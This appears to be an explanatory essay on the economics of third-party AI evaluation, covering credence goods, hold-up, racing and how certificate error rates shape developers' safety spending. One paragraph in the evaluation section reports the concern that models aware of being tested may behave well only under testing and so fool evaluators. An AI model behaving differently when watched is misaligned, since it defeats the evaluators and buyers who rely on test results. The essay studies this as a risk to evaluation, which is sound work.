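# Third-party evaluation and AI developers' investment in safety when buyers cannot verify quality

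## What buyers of AI cannot check, and what evaluators are asked to do

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence, a body outside an AI company tests the company's models or reviews how the company manages their risks. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards, and some of them publish what they find. People mostly discuss the practice as a way to catch problems before release, but it also bears on companies' incentive to invest in safety. Making a model safer costs money, and a company has more reason to spend it if customers will pay extra for the safer product. Customers have trouble doing so when they cannot tell which product is safer.

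Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customer accounts. An agent is a program, built around an AI model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. This one would read customers' messages, look up balances, block lost cards and move money. The bank, which is the buyer, pays for access to a model built by another company, the developer. A third party, the evaluator, may issue a certificate, which is a published statement that the model passed some test or met some standard.

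Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a similar purchase, with competing travel agencies in place of the bank. The agencies buy access to a model for a customer chatbot, and an agency's reputation suffers when the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer chooses its safety spending first and bargains over fees afterwards. It may spend too little because the fees do not give it the full value created by that spending. The agencies already know how safe the model is when they bargain, so better information alone would not correct the underspending.

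### Three conditions

The bank's developer could fail to recover its spending on safety for several reasons, and a certificate helps with some more than others.

The most familiar reason is that the buyer cannot see the quality. The bank can run the agent through a few thousand mock conversations and time its answers. It is much harder for the bank to find out how often the agent will follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an email, or how hard the developer worked to prevent this. The developer knows more but publishes only part of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. Certificates are best suited to this problem of hidden quality. An evaluator examines what the bank cannot and reports the result, which in principle solves the problem except for the evaluator's own errors.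 The error that matters most to the bank is the false pass, where an unsafe product receives a certificate.

Even when both sides can see quality, they may be unable to enforce a contract based on it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish what a customer can observe from what anyone can prove in court. A driver may see that the car still has its fault but be unable to prove it to a judge. Suppose that after six months the bank's engineers and the developer's engineers privately agree that the agent treats confused customers badly, pushing through transfers that a good clerk would have stopped to question. A clause promising "sound judgement with vulnerable customers" gives a judge little to measure. The bank therefore cannot bind itself in advance to pay more for good judgement, and the two sides settle the price after the developer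 has spent the money, which allows what economists call hold-up.

A certificate can help here too, by giving the parties something to write into the contract. They can agree that the fee rises if a named evaluator passes the model on a named test, and a court then needs to establish only whether the model passed. This only partly solves the problem, because the contract still doesn't cover what the test leaves out, and a developer whose fee depends on the test has a reason to focus on passing it.

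A certificate alone does not reduce harm to outsiders, because buyers have little reason to act on the information it provides. Suppose a bank buys access to a model, and a stranger uses the same model to write software that shuts down the computers of a hospital that bought nothing. Even if the bank knew the exact probability of such an attack, and a court could establish every fact about it, the bank would have no commercial reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to attackers. Somebody has to attach a consequence to the certificate, such as a legislature that forbids release without one or an insurer that charges more. Tsoy's results do not cover this kind of harm. They concern everyday errors and leave out catastrophic risks, and in the main version of the analysis the developer bears no liability for accidents.

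These conditions overlap in practice. The bank's own customers did not buy the model either. If the agent empties an account and the bank has to refund the money, the buyer bears the loss. But if the agent leaks payment records and the customers never learn the source, most of the harm falls on people who were not part of the sale, and the bank may not find out about it either.

### Why safety is close to a credence good

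Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes search goods, such as clothing, which the buyer inspects before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality the buyer learns by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not know even after consuming them.

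The term has since come to cover two situations. In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs. A driver whose mechanic replaces the engine can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have been enough. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but finds it hard to verify that he got it, as with organic food or tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins. AI safety mostly falls into the second category. The bank knows that it wants an agent that does not leak account details. The difference matters when applying evidence from other goods to AI, because Dulleck and colleagues designed their experiment around the first category.

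A bank buying an AI agent can check its speed, price and tone in an afternoon. Safety is harder to check because the failures that matter are rare. Suppose one model makes a serious account error once in 100,000 conversations and a rival makes one once in a million. If the bank tries each on 10,000 conversations, the worse model has about a 90% chance of making no errors and the better one about 99%. If neither makes an error, the bank has learned hardly anything about which is safer. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below one in 100,000, it would need roughly 300,000 error-free conversations.

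A large bank might have that many conversations fairly soon after the purchase. For errors that its staff notice, the agent is therefore an experience good, though its quality takes time to learn. But staff will miss some failures, and a leak may surface months later with nothing to connect it to the agent. Attackers do not strike at random, so a year without incidents can mean that nobody has tried yet. Developers also keep changing their models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and the bank's own record of clean conversations presumably can too.

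### The lemons argument

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how badly hidden quality can damage a market, using the example of used cars, where "lemons" are the bad ones. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. If everyone knew *x*, every car would have a price that suited both sides. Now suppose only the owners know *x*. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. That average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, to a buyer, so buyers will not pay *p*. Lowering the price does not help, because the better cars still on offer then leave the market too. At prices above 2, every car is on offer, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car therefore sells at any price, although every car is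 worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Unlike the car sellers in this example, who don't control the quality of their cars, a developer chooses how safe to make its model. The part of Akerlof's paper most relevant to investment is a remark in the introduction that, when buyers judge by a market-wide statistic, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers. Suppose five developers look equally safe to buyers, who pay each of them for the average. If one developer makes its model worth $10 million more to its buyers, the average rises by $2 million, and all five developers collect an extra $2 million each. The developer will therefore spend no more than $2 million on the improvement, even though it is worth $10 million to buyers.

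AI buyers know developers by name, so their market is not quite like one in which used cars are sold anonymously. Akerlof listed brand names, along with guarantees and licensing, among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, because a disappointed customer can stop buying the brand. But this works only if customers find out that they have reason to be disappointed, and with a credence good they often don't. Brundage and colleagues think the lemons problem does apply to the most capable models, because careful developers bear higher costs while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money.

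Developers' published results may not be enough for buyers to identify a good AI system. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experiment on simulated markets for AI systems, some of the low-quality systems are as accurate as the good ones but worse on a second dimension of quality, so their sellers gain by advertising the accuracy score. A bank that relied on this score could buy a low-quality system even though the score was true.

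### What an evaluation consists of

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Their aims vary a good deal.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system or give real help with dangerous biology. Behaviour tests examine what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies or takes actions that nobody assigned to it. In the bank's case, an evaluator might give the agent an urgent request and see whether it skips the identity check to finish the job. Safeguard tests are attacks on the protections the developer has added, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. In a review of company practices, the evaluator reads internal risk assessments, interviews staff and checks whether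 the company followed its own written rules when it decided to release the model.

Brundage and colleagues also distinguish evaluation, which measures or characterises something, from verification, which confirms a specific claim. They use "audit" only for a systematic, evidence-based examination of whether a company's claims are accurate or whether it meets the relevant standards.

These kinds of work are more useful to some parties than to others. Whether a model could help someone make a pathogen matters enormously to the public but has very little effect on the bank's accounts. The bank would get more from tests of behaviour and safeguards, and from a review of practices if it plans to keep buying later versions. But Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, found that outside assessments concentrated on capabilities and, increasingly, on behaviour, with much less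 attention to safeguards or to how companies govern risk. Part of evaluators' work therefore concerns external harm, where buyers' willingness to pay does the least to encourage investment in safety.

An evaluator has a large advantage over the bank's own trial because it can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary use. With enough access, it can test a version of the model without safeguards to learn how much harm could result if the safeguards failed, and it can read documents that the bank will never see.

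Even so, test results may not mean much outside the settings of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure they do. OpenAI's Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. If a model behaves well only when tested, even a careful evaluator will wrongly pass it. But Mallen also said there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

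How far a buyer can rely on a certificate depends on how thoroughly the evaluator investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an evaluator works for perhaps a few weeks, takes the company's statements largely at face value, and might report finding no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. Such an evaluator would catch glaring failures but miss deliberate concealment. At the highest level, which they judged infeasible when they wrote, the evaluator assumes that the company will exploit any opportunity to cheat. A bank told only that a system was "evaluated" cannot tell which level of assurance it is getting.

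### Who evaluates, and what "independent" means

First-party evaluation is the developer's own testing. In contracted evaluation, an outside body does the testing under an agreement with the developer, accepting conditions in return for some access. Independent evaluation, in the strict sense, needs no such agreement, and evaluators usually have to work with the publicly available product. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off in which company staff have access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Bommasani and colleagues favour safe harbors (legal protection for outside evaluators), partly because outsiders can reveal information that developers do not disclose.

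In everyday use, "independent" also covers contracted work. In September 2026 executives of six technology companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, signed a voluntary pledge at the White House that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The phrase does not specify who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who controls what it can examine, or who controls what it publishes.

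A developer that pays its evaluator can threaten to stop, and one that chooses its evaluator can sound out several and use only the one with the favourable answer. A developer that controls access decides how many days the evaluator gets, which version of the model it tests and whether it sees anything beyond the model's outputs, so the developer can weaken a test without influencing anyone's judgement. Control of publication may be the least visible of these four powers. If a developer can suppress a failure, the bank cannot tell whether a missing report means that the model failed or that nobody tested it.

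An evaluator can be independent in one of these ways but not in another. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, reports that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. According to NPR, it has also disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Removing the fee would therefore not be enough to make an evaluator independent. Under current contracts, developers have a large say over access and publication, and several new laws and proposals would take some of these decisions away from them.

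This leaves two questions for the bank and its developer. Would the prospect of a certificate lead the developer to spend more on safety? And could the bank believe the certificate, given who paid for it, who chose the evaluator and what the evaluator could see and publish? The first depends partly on the second, since the bank has no reason to pay more for a certificate it does not believe. But if the bank trusts a test that unsafe models pass easily, the developer can collect the higher price without making the model any safer.

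## The hold-up account of safety investment

A developer may spend too little on safety even when the bank buying its model can see exactly how safe the model is. One reason is hold-up. By the time the two sides settle a price, the developer has already spent the money on safety, and it will accept any price that leaves it better off than not selling. The bank knows this and bargains the price down, taking part of the gain from the safety work. A developer that expects this counts only its own share of the gain when deciding how much to spend, so it spends less than the two sides would have chosen together.

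### Where the argument comes from

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) describe a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. He breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off the machine costs $4,000. Once the press is in place, a second publisher would pay him only $3,500 a day. Without that publisher, he could move the press elsewhere and clear $1,000 a day. The first publisher can therefore cut its offer to just above $3,500 and still get its pages printed. The owner then loses almost $2,000 a day, and without the second publisher he could lose up to $3,000.

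The danger of hold-up depends on what the investor could earn from somebody else. Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A newspaper needs a nearby press immediately, whereas a book publisher can wait for any press in the country.

They also pointed out that the press owner can hold up the publisher if the publisher has nowhere else to print tomorrow's paper. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around one developer's model is in the publisher's position. This dependence should raise the developer's share of the gain from later safety work, but it also gives the bank a reason to depend less on one supplier.

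Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assume that two managers each make an investment that the other can see but neither can prove to a court. There are too many possibilities for them to specify in advance how they will use their machines. Once the relevant choices become clear, they bargain over them at no cost, so they always make good use of what they have built, and only the earlier investment is inefficient. For example, if a printer and a publisher have a contract with no clause on a second print run, and a second run turns out to be profitable, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it and can charge for agreeing. Ownership therefore determines who gets the gain and who has a reason to invest. If one firm buys the other, the buyer has more incentive to invest, but the manager who has lost control has less reason to make an effort.

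Grossman and Hart add in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes belong to the owner in the same way. If the bank's contract doesn't mention outside testing, the developer decides whether to give an evaluator access.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) asked how far a written contract can protect investment when the parties can renegotiate it. In their model, a court can tell whether the two sides traded, but if they didn't, it can't tell which of them refused. Either side can then reopen the price by threatening not to trade, and investment generally falls short of the best level.

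### The bank and the developer in numbers

The developer chooses *e*, the probability that its model turns out to be safe, and pays 62.5*e*² for it. A safe model is worth 100 to the bank and an unsafe one is worth nothing. Safety gets more expensive as it improves, so raising *e* from 0 to 0.4 costs 10, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 costs another 30.

If the bank and the developer were a single company, it would maximise 100*e* − 62.5*e*². An extra percentage point of safety is worth 1 and costs about 1.25*e*, so the company would invest in safety until *e* reached 0.8. The expected value would then be 80 and the cost 40, for a net value of 40.

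If the developer and the bank are separate, the bank sees whether the model is safe, and they split the gain equally after the developer has spent its money. A safe model then sells for 50, so the developer maximises 50*e* − 62.5*e*² and chooses *e* = 0.4. The developer earns 10 and the bank earns 20. Their joint gain of 30 is 10 less than it would be at *e* = 0.8, but at that level the developer would take in 40, spend 40 and earn nothing.

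Suppose instead that the bank can never tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so it pays the same price for both. Any money the developer spends on safety then reduces its profit by the same amount, so it spends nothing. Because the bank expects this, it offers nothing.

| Situation | What the developer earns, before costs | *e* chosen | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 100*e* | 0.8 | 40 |
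| Bank sees quality and takes half the gain | 50*e* | 0.4 | 30 |
| Bank cannot see quality | The same whatever *e* is | 0 | 0 |

Only the 0.4 case is hold-up. Economists call the last case hidden action, because the bank cannot see what the developer did and so cannot reward it. The two are easy to confuse because in both the developer underspends on something buyers value, but they respond differently to a change in bargaining power. If the bank can see quality and the developer keeps a share *s* of the gain, the developer chooses *e* = 0.8*s*. A developer with all the bargaining power (*s* = 1) would therefore choose 0.8, which eliminates the hold-up. If the bank cannot see quality, bargaining power has no effect, because the bank won't pay more for a safe model. A certificate that only informs the buyer would raise *e* only from 0 to 0.4 if nothing else changes.

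Zero investment is an extreme result, because real banks eventually notice some failures and real developers have other reasons to avoid them. But for the rare failures that a bank's own trials would miss, hidden action seems to be a larger problem than hold-up, which matters mainly for the qualities that both sides can see.

### Why a contract may not help

The natural remedy for hold-up is to agree on a price before the developer spends anything. Whether this works depends on who benefits directly from the investment. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) distinguishes selfish investments, which benefit the investor, from cooperative ones, which benefit the investor's partner.

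Work that makes the model cheaper to run is a selfish investment, because the developer gets the benefit. If the price is fixed at 60 and the developer cuts its running costs by 5, it keeps the 5, so a fixed price gives it the right incentive to cut costs. Safety work is mostly a cooperative investment, because it improves what the bank receives. The developer collects 60 whether or not the model is safe, so it has no reason to spend anything on safety. A fixed price can therefore shift a developer's effort from safety to cost-cutting.

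Giving the bank the right, but not the obligation, to buy the model at 90 doesn't solve the problem, because the bank can let that right lapse and bargain for a lower price. If the bank used its right to buy a safe model and rejected an unsafe one, the developer would earn 90*e* and choose 0.72, which is close to the best level. But when the bank lets its right to buy a safe model lapse, the two sides can still gain 100 by trading, so they bargain again, as they would have without a contract, and settle on 50. A developer that foresees this chooses 0.4 again.

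Hausch and Che find that this failure is general. If the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, contracting over a cooperative investment has no value, and they would do just as well to bargain after the investment is made.

The result depends on its assumptions. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, finds that contracts are generally valuable in the same setting under a different assumption about what the buyer and seller know. Che and Sákovics, in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, find that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the parties can keep investing until they agree on terms and both are patient enough. AI developers keep working on their models while they negotiate with customers, so this version may fit them better than one with a single, final investment.

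### Ways round an unprovable quality

Some economists doubt that unverifiable quality is such an obstacle. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that parties who cannot describe future events in a contract may still foresee what those events would be worth to them. That can be enough to design a game in which they reveal afterwards what happened.

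In one possible game of this kind, the bank declares the model safe or unsafe. If it says safe, it pays 100. If it says unsafe, it gets the model for nothing unless the developer challenges the declaration. If the developer does, the bank pays a fine of 60 and can then buy the model for 50 or decline it. If the bank declines, the developer also pays a fine of 60.

A bank that has falsely called a safe model unsafe will buy it at 50, since the model is worth 100, but the fine leaves the bank with a net loss of 10. It would have broken even by telling the truth. If the model is unsafe, the bank will refuse to buy it at that price, so the developer has no reason to challenge the bank's claim. The bank therefore tells the truth, the developer earns 100*e* and chooses *e* = 0.8, and the court only has to collect the payments.

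A bank's lawyers seem unlikely to agree to this game, because the bank would have to pay 60 if it mistook a safe model for an unsafe one. The game also relies on fines that go to a third party, and once a fine is due, the bank and the developer would both gain by calling the game off and sharing the money. It works only if both of them know whether the model is safe.

*Relationship-Specific Investment and Multiple Interested Parties* (Oexl, 2018) proposes a simpler contract, which relies on a court being able to tell whether somebody bought a product even if it cannot tell whether the product is good. The bank gets the right to buy the model for 1, and a second bank or an outside financier promises to pay the developer 99 if the first bank does so. The first bank has no use for an unsafe model even at a price of 1, so it buys only if the model is safe. The developer again earns 100*e* and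 chooses 0.8. Payments at signing can compensate anyone who would otherwise lose from the arrangement.

Oexl acknowledges that collusion is the weak point. The developer could pay the first bank to take an unsafe model and then collect the 99, or the two banks could agree to avoid the extra payment. She argues that collusion is less of a concern when there are many buyers or when buyers cannot communicate. A more basic difficulty for AI is that her buyers see the quality before they buy. If a bank cannot tell whether the agent leaks data, its decision to buy gives no information about leaks.

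### A supply chain for AI

In Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies and their chatbots, the developer, or provider, first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then bargains separately with each agency, or downstream firm, over an access fee. A number between 0 and 1 represents the developer's bargaining power. Each firm may then add safety training on its own data. Finally, the firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

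The firms bear the cost of accidents, and that cost falls as the training data grow. If a firm adds *k* data points to the provider's *n*, its cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*ʳ)ˢ

where *a* is what would remain with perfect training, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, and *s* measures how quickly more data bring that penalty down. The exponent *r* lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general-purpose data suit each firm's task less well than the firm's own. With *r* at one half, 10,000 of the provider's data points do as much for a firm as 100 of its own. But the provider's data help every firm at once.

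The provider underinvests because it receives only part of what its data save the firms, and the shortfall can be large. With flat subscription fees, equal bargaining power, *r* at one half and firms that do some training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but negotiating separately after the data have been collected doesn't produce that payment.

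In this case, however, the chatbots end up no less safe, because each firm has its own safety target and makes up whatever the provider leaves out. The provider's underinvestment wastes money, since several firms pay separately for work the provider could have done once. The provider's choice determines the safety of the final product only when the firms add nothing themselves. In the model, this happens if there are enough firms to make a large investment worthwhile for the provider.

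Competition among the firms, by contrast, encourages investment in safety. A travel agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more trips, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain to the agency but not to the industry as a whole, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider's fees also reflect this private gain. With five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm values a reduction in its costs at 2⅓ times what that reduction is worth to the industry. If the firms do no training themselves, a provider that charges subscription fees and has half the bargaining power will invest slightly more than maximises industry profit. With 30% of the bargaining power, it will invest less. Whether the provider underinvests in this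 model therefore depends on the numbers.

In one extension, Tsoy adds rival providers. Fees fall but investment doesn't change, because a rival's offer lowers the fee by the same amount however much the provider has invested. Investment depends on how much the fee rises with safety, and a low fee can still rise steeply. In another extension, moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider doesn't change investment either, because the provider charges more. New liability, on top of what the firms already bear, can raise investment.

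One objection to treating this as hold-up is that safety investment here is a number of data points, which a court can count. The parties could write that number into a contract without specifying quality, and Oexl notes that hold-up disappears if the investment itself is verifiable. The likely reply is that a developer with a contractual quota would collect the cheapest data that satisfied it, and that the useful part of safety work can't be counted. That reply seems right, but it lies outside the model.

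The analysis is also purely theoretical. It assumes that AI does not drive firms out of their markets, that the penalty for imperfect training is small, and that everyday errors become predictably less frequent as training data grow. It does not cover catastrophic risks.

### List prices and repeat business

Having many customers does not reduce hold-up for a developer with enough computing power to sell the same model to every bank. A second bank does not replace the first, because the developer would have sold to it anyway. If each bank bargains its way to half the gain, the developer gets half of the total, however many banks there are. Hold-up does fade for the owner of a press when there is a second publisher nearby, because the press can serve only one publisher at a time.

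Having many customers helps for a different reason. It makes it practical for a developer not to bargain. A small firm that buys access at a published price cannot haggle, and if a developer gave one customer a discount, others would soon ask for the same. If all buyers were alike and could see quality, a developer with a fixed list price could charge 100 for a safe model and would choose 0.8.

But buyers value safety differently. Suppose a safe model is worth 100 to half of them and 60 to the other half, and the developer cannot tell which is which. Charging 100 brings in an average of 50 per potential customer, because half refuse, while charging 60 brings in 60. The developer therefore charges 60 and chooses an *e* of 0.48. The average value is 80, so the best level of *e* would be 0.64. The buyers who value safety most each keep a surplus of 40 without bargaining, because the developer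 cannot identify them.

Private knowledge of this kind can also encourage investment if the party that has it is the one that invests. Krähmer (2024), in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, studies a buyer who invests in secret before the seller names a price. For example, a manufacturer might need a part from a single supplier. The part will be worth either 50 or 100 to the manufacturer, which can raise the probability *f* of the higher value at a cost of 10*f* + 50*f*². If the supplier could see the value, it would charge that amount, and the manufacturer would invest nothing. If the supplier cannot see the value and the manufacturer chooses an *f* of 0.4, the supplier can charge 100 and earn 40 on average, or charge 50 and always earn 50, so it charges 50. The manufacturer keeps the difference whenever the part turns out to be worth 100, and 0.4 is the best level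 of investment. Krähmer shows that the result is not always this good and depends on how steeply costs rise and whether riskier investments are cheaper.

Very little of this applies to a developer that invests in secret. The manufacturer profits from its secret because it gets the extra value itself, whereas the extra value from the developer's investment goes to the bank. A developer with an unsafe model is also just as willing to sell at any given price as one with a safe model, since both have already spent their money, so investing secretly in safety earns the developer nothing. The result applies better to the bank, if the bank spends money on getting more out of the agent and doesn't tell the developer how much more it gets.

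Repeat business is a more promising answer to hold-up. Klein and colleagues thought that the threat of losing future business was a major way firms enforce their agreements. Suppose the bank promises to pay 100 for every safe model, although it could bargain the price down to 50 each time. In return, the developer pays the bank a lump sum before each deal, large enough to give it all of the extra 10 that the two gain by moving from 0.4 to 0.8. If the bank breaks its promise, it saves 50 once and loses 10 on every later deal. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile only if the bank expects more than five later deals and cares about them nearly as much as the present one.

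A large bank that buys each new version of a model might well expect that many. The arrangement still works only if both sides can observe quality, because otherwise the bank cannot know when it owes the 100.

Hold-up is most plausible for a large, custom-built project that the customer is unlikely to repeat. A customer paying list prices has little power to hold up a developer. If such customers get too little safety, a more likely reason is that they cannot verify quality.

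### Racing as a rival explanation

A developer might also cut safety because careful work takes time and a competitor is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each of which can improve its chances of winning by skimping on precautions. In the model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, and when they know more about one another's capabilities. Evaluators who publish capability scores could therefore add to the risk, though this result comes from a stylised contest with a single winner.

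Racing can produce the same numbers as hold-up. Suppose two developers each sell to their own bank, which sees quality and pays the full 100 for a safe model, so there is no hold-up. But safety work delays release, and for every 0.1 by which one developer's *e* exceeds the other's, it loses 5 in other sales to its rival. If both choose 0.8, each earns 40. Either could drop to 0.4, which would lose it 10 on sales to its bank but gain it 20 in other sales from its rival. Both therefore drop to 0.4, so neither gains sales from the other, and each earns 30.

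An outsider who saw only that developers choose 0.4 could not tell whether hold-up or racing was the cause. A developer with no competitors would still underspend if its customers held it up, but not because of racing. More bargaining power should raise a developer's safety spending under hold-up, while a bigger lead should raise it in a race. The two can also operate together. If the banks in the racing example took half the gain, both developers would choose 0.

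Racing and hold-up also differ in how a legal minimum would affect profits. If a law required an *e* of 0.8, both racing developers would earn 40 instead of 30 and might welcome the law. The profit of a developer that faces hold-up would fall from 10 to zero.

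## What a certificate can restore in theory

A certificate gives a developer a reason to make its model safer if safer models are more likely to pass and buyers pay more for a model that has passed. The strength of that reason depends on how often the test is wrong and who keeps the extra money. Suppose for now that the evaluator is honest, so it applies the same test to every developer and reports what it finds, though it sometimes makes mistakes.

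### What the developer earns from a test

The bank still values a safe model at 100 and an unsafe one at nothing, and the developer still pays 62.5*e*² for a probability *e* of safety. Without an evaluator, the developer spends nothing on safety because the bank cannot see quality. Now an evaluator tests the finished model and publishes the result. Safe models always pass, and unsafe ones pass with probability *q*, the false-pass rate. The developer has all the bargaining power, so the bank pays whatever the model is worth on average, given the result.

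If the developer raises *e* by one percentage point, its chance of passing rises by only 1 − *q* points, because some unsafe models would have passed anyway. Each pass brings in the certification premium, the difference between the price of a model that passed and the price of one that failed. The developer therefore keeps spending until

marginal cost of *e* = (pass rate of safe models − false-pass rate) × certification premium

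The premium depends on how safe the bank expects models to be. Suppose the false-pass rate is 0.2 and the bank expects an *e* of 0.55. Out of 100 models, 55 are safe and pass, while 45 are unsafe and 9 of those pass. So 55 of the 64 models that pass are safe, and the bank pays about 86 for a model that passes. It pays nothing for a model that fails, since only unsafe models fail. The developer's reward for extra safety is 0.8 × 86, or about 69. Its marginal cost at 0.55 is 125 × 0.55, also about 69, so the developer chooses an *e* of 0.55, as the bank expected.

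For any *q*, the price of a passed model is 100*e* / (*e* + *q*(1 − *e*)). Putting this into the condition gives *e* = 0.8 − *q*/(1 − *q*), as long as the result is positive.

| False-pass rate | *e* chosen | Price of a passed model | Joint gain, before the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 100 | 40.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 96 | 39.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 86 | 36.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 66 | 28.5 |
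| 0.4 | 0.13 | 28 | 12.2 |
| Above about 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first few errors do little harm, but later ones do a great deal. A higher false-pass rate makes safety work less likely to change the result and lowers the value of a pass. The developer then invests less in safety, which lowers the value of a pass further.

The bank's own trial of 10,000 conversations would be far too weak to serve as a certificate. If the bank counts a model that makes a serious error once in 100,000 conversations as unsafe, the trial's false-pass rate is about 0.9, which is too high to sustain any investment. A trial of 300,000 conversations that fails a model for a single serious error would pass about 5% of these unsafe models. It would also fail about a quarter of safer models that make a serious error once in a million conversations. With these pass and fail rates, the same calculation gives an *e* of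 roughly 0.4. An evaluator that searches for failures should do better than either trial.

### When buyers expect nothing

At any positive false-pass rate, an *e* of zero is also an equilibrium. If the bank believes that no developer invests in safety, it treats every pass as an error and pays nothing for it. The developer then has no reason to invest, so the bank's belief is correct. A test with no false passes avoids this outcome, because even a bank that expects no investment must accept that a model is safe if it passes.

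The trap is not very stable when the test is good. Suppose the false-pass rate is 0.2 and the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is safe. A pass is then worth about 5, enough for the developer to choose an *e* of about 0.03. A bank that learned this would pay more for the next pass, and both its estimate and *e* would rise towards 0.55. At a false-pass rate of 0.4, they would rise much more slowly.

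The bank would have to infer developers' investment from something other than its own experience of the product, such as the share of models that pass. With a false-pass rate of 0.2, about 20 models in 100 pass if nobody invests and 64 pass if developers choose 0.55. Buyers could tell these cases apart if they knew the evaluator's error rate and it published the models that failed, not only those that passed.

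An evaluator can also err by failing safe models. If it never passes an unsafe model but fails one safe model in five, the developer chooses about 0.52, close to the 0.55 it chooses when the evaluator instead passes one unsafe model in five. But there is no trap, because a pass still proves that the model is safe. A strict test therefore seems better for a new evaluator that buyers do not yet trust, though good developers will complain.

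### Why information does not cure hold-up

So far the developer has kept the whole gain. If the bank bargains after the result comes out and takes half, the developer's reward for each pass halves, and *e* becomes 0.4 − *q*/(1 − *q*). A perfect test gives 0.4, the same level as under hold-up when the bank could see quality for itself. A false-pass rate of 0.2 leaves only 0.15, and investment stops once the rate exceeds about 0.29. An error rate that is tolerable for a developer selling at list prices can therefore end investment by one that bargains with a powerful customer.

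More information can make hold-up worse because, as in Krähmer's model, secrecy can protect an investment that benefits the investor. In *Information control in the hold-up problem*, Nguyen and Tan (2019) give the example of a supplier that could lower its own costs and a manufacturer that would demand a lower price if it found out. The two firms can preserve the supplier's incentive to invest by choosing suitable limits on how often and where the manufacturer inspects the supplier's plant. An evaluator that told the bank how cheaply the developer can run its model might likewise discourage the developer from cutting its costs, which is a reason to limit safety reports to safety.

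### The certificate as a contract term

The bank and the developer can sign a contract, before the developer spends anything, that sets one price for passing the test and another for failing it. The bank then can't bargain the price down afterwards, and its beliefs about other developers no longer matter. With a false-pass rate of 0.2, the developer's reward for extra safety is 0.8 times the gap between the two prices. The marginal cost at an *e* of 0.8 is 100, so the gap has to be 125 for the developer to choose that level.

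The gap is larger than the value of a safe model because it has to make up for the unsafe models that pass. In one version of the contract, the bank pays the developer 100 after a pass, and the developer pays the bank 25 after a failure. When *e* is 0.8, the model passes 84% of the time, so the developer receives 80 on average, spends 40 and keeps 40. The bank breaks even. If the bank wants half of the developer's gain of 40, it can pay 80 after a pass and charge the developer 45 after a failure. The gap is still 125, so the incentive is the same.

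Stremitzer (2008), in *Standard Breach Remedies, Quality Thresholds, and Cooperative Investments*, makes the general case for contracts of this kind. For example, a carmaker hires an engineering firm to design an engine, and the firm's spending on the prototype mainly benefits the carmaker. No court can determine exactly what the prototype is worth, but an expert may be able to testify that it is better or worse than a benchmark, such as an engine a competitor already sells. If the prototype beats the benchmark, either side can enforce the agreed price. If it falls short, the carmaker can cancel and recover its money, or insist on delivery. Stremitzer proves that, for any benchmark in a wide range, some price leads the firm to invest the best amount, even though the two sides can renegotiate.

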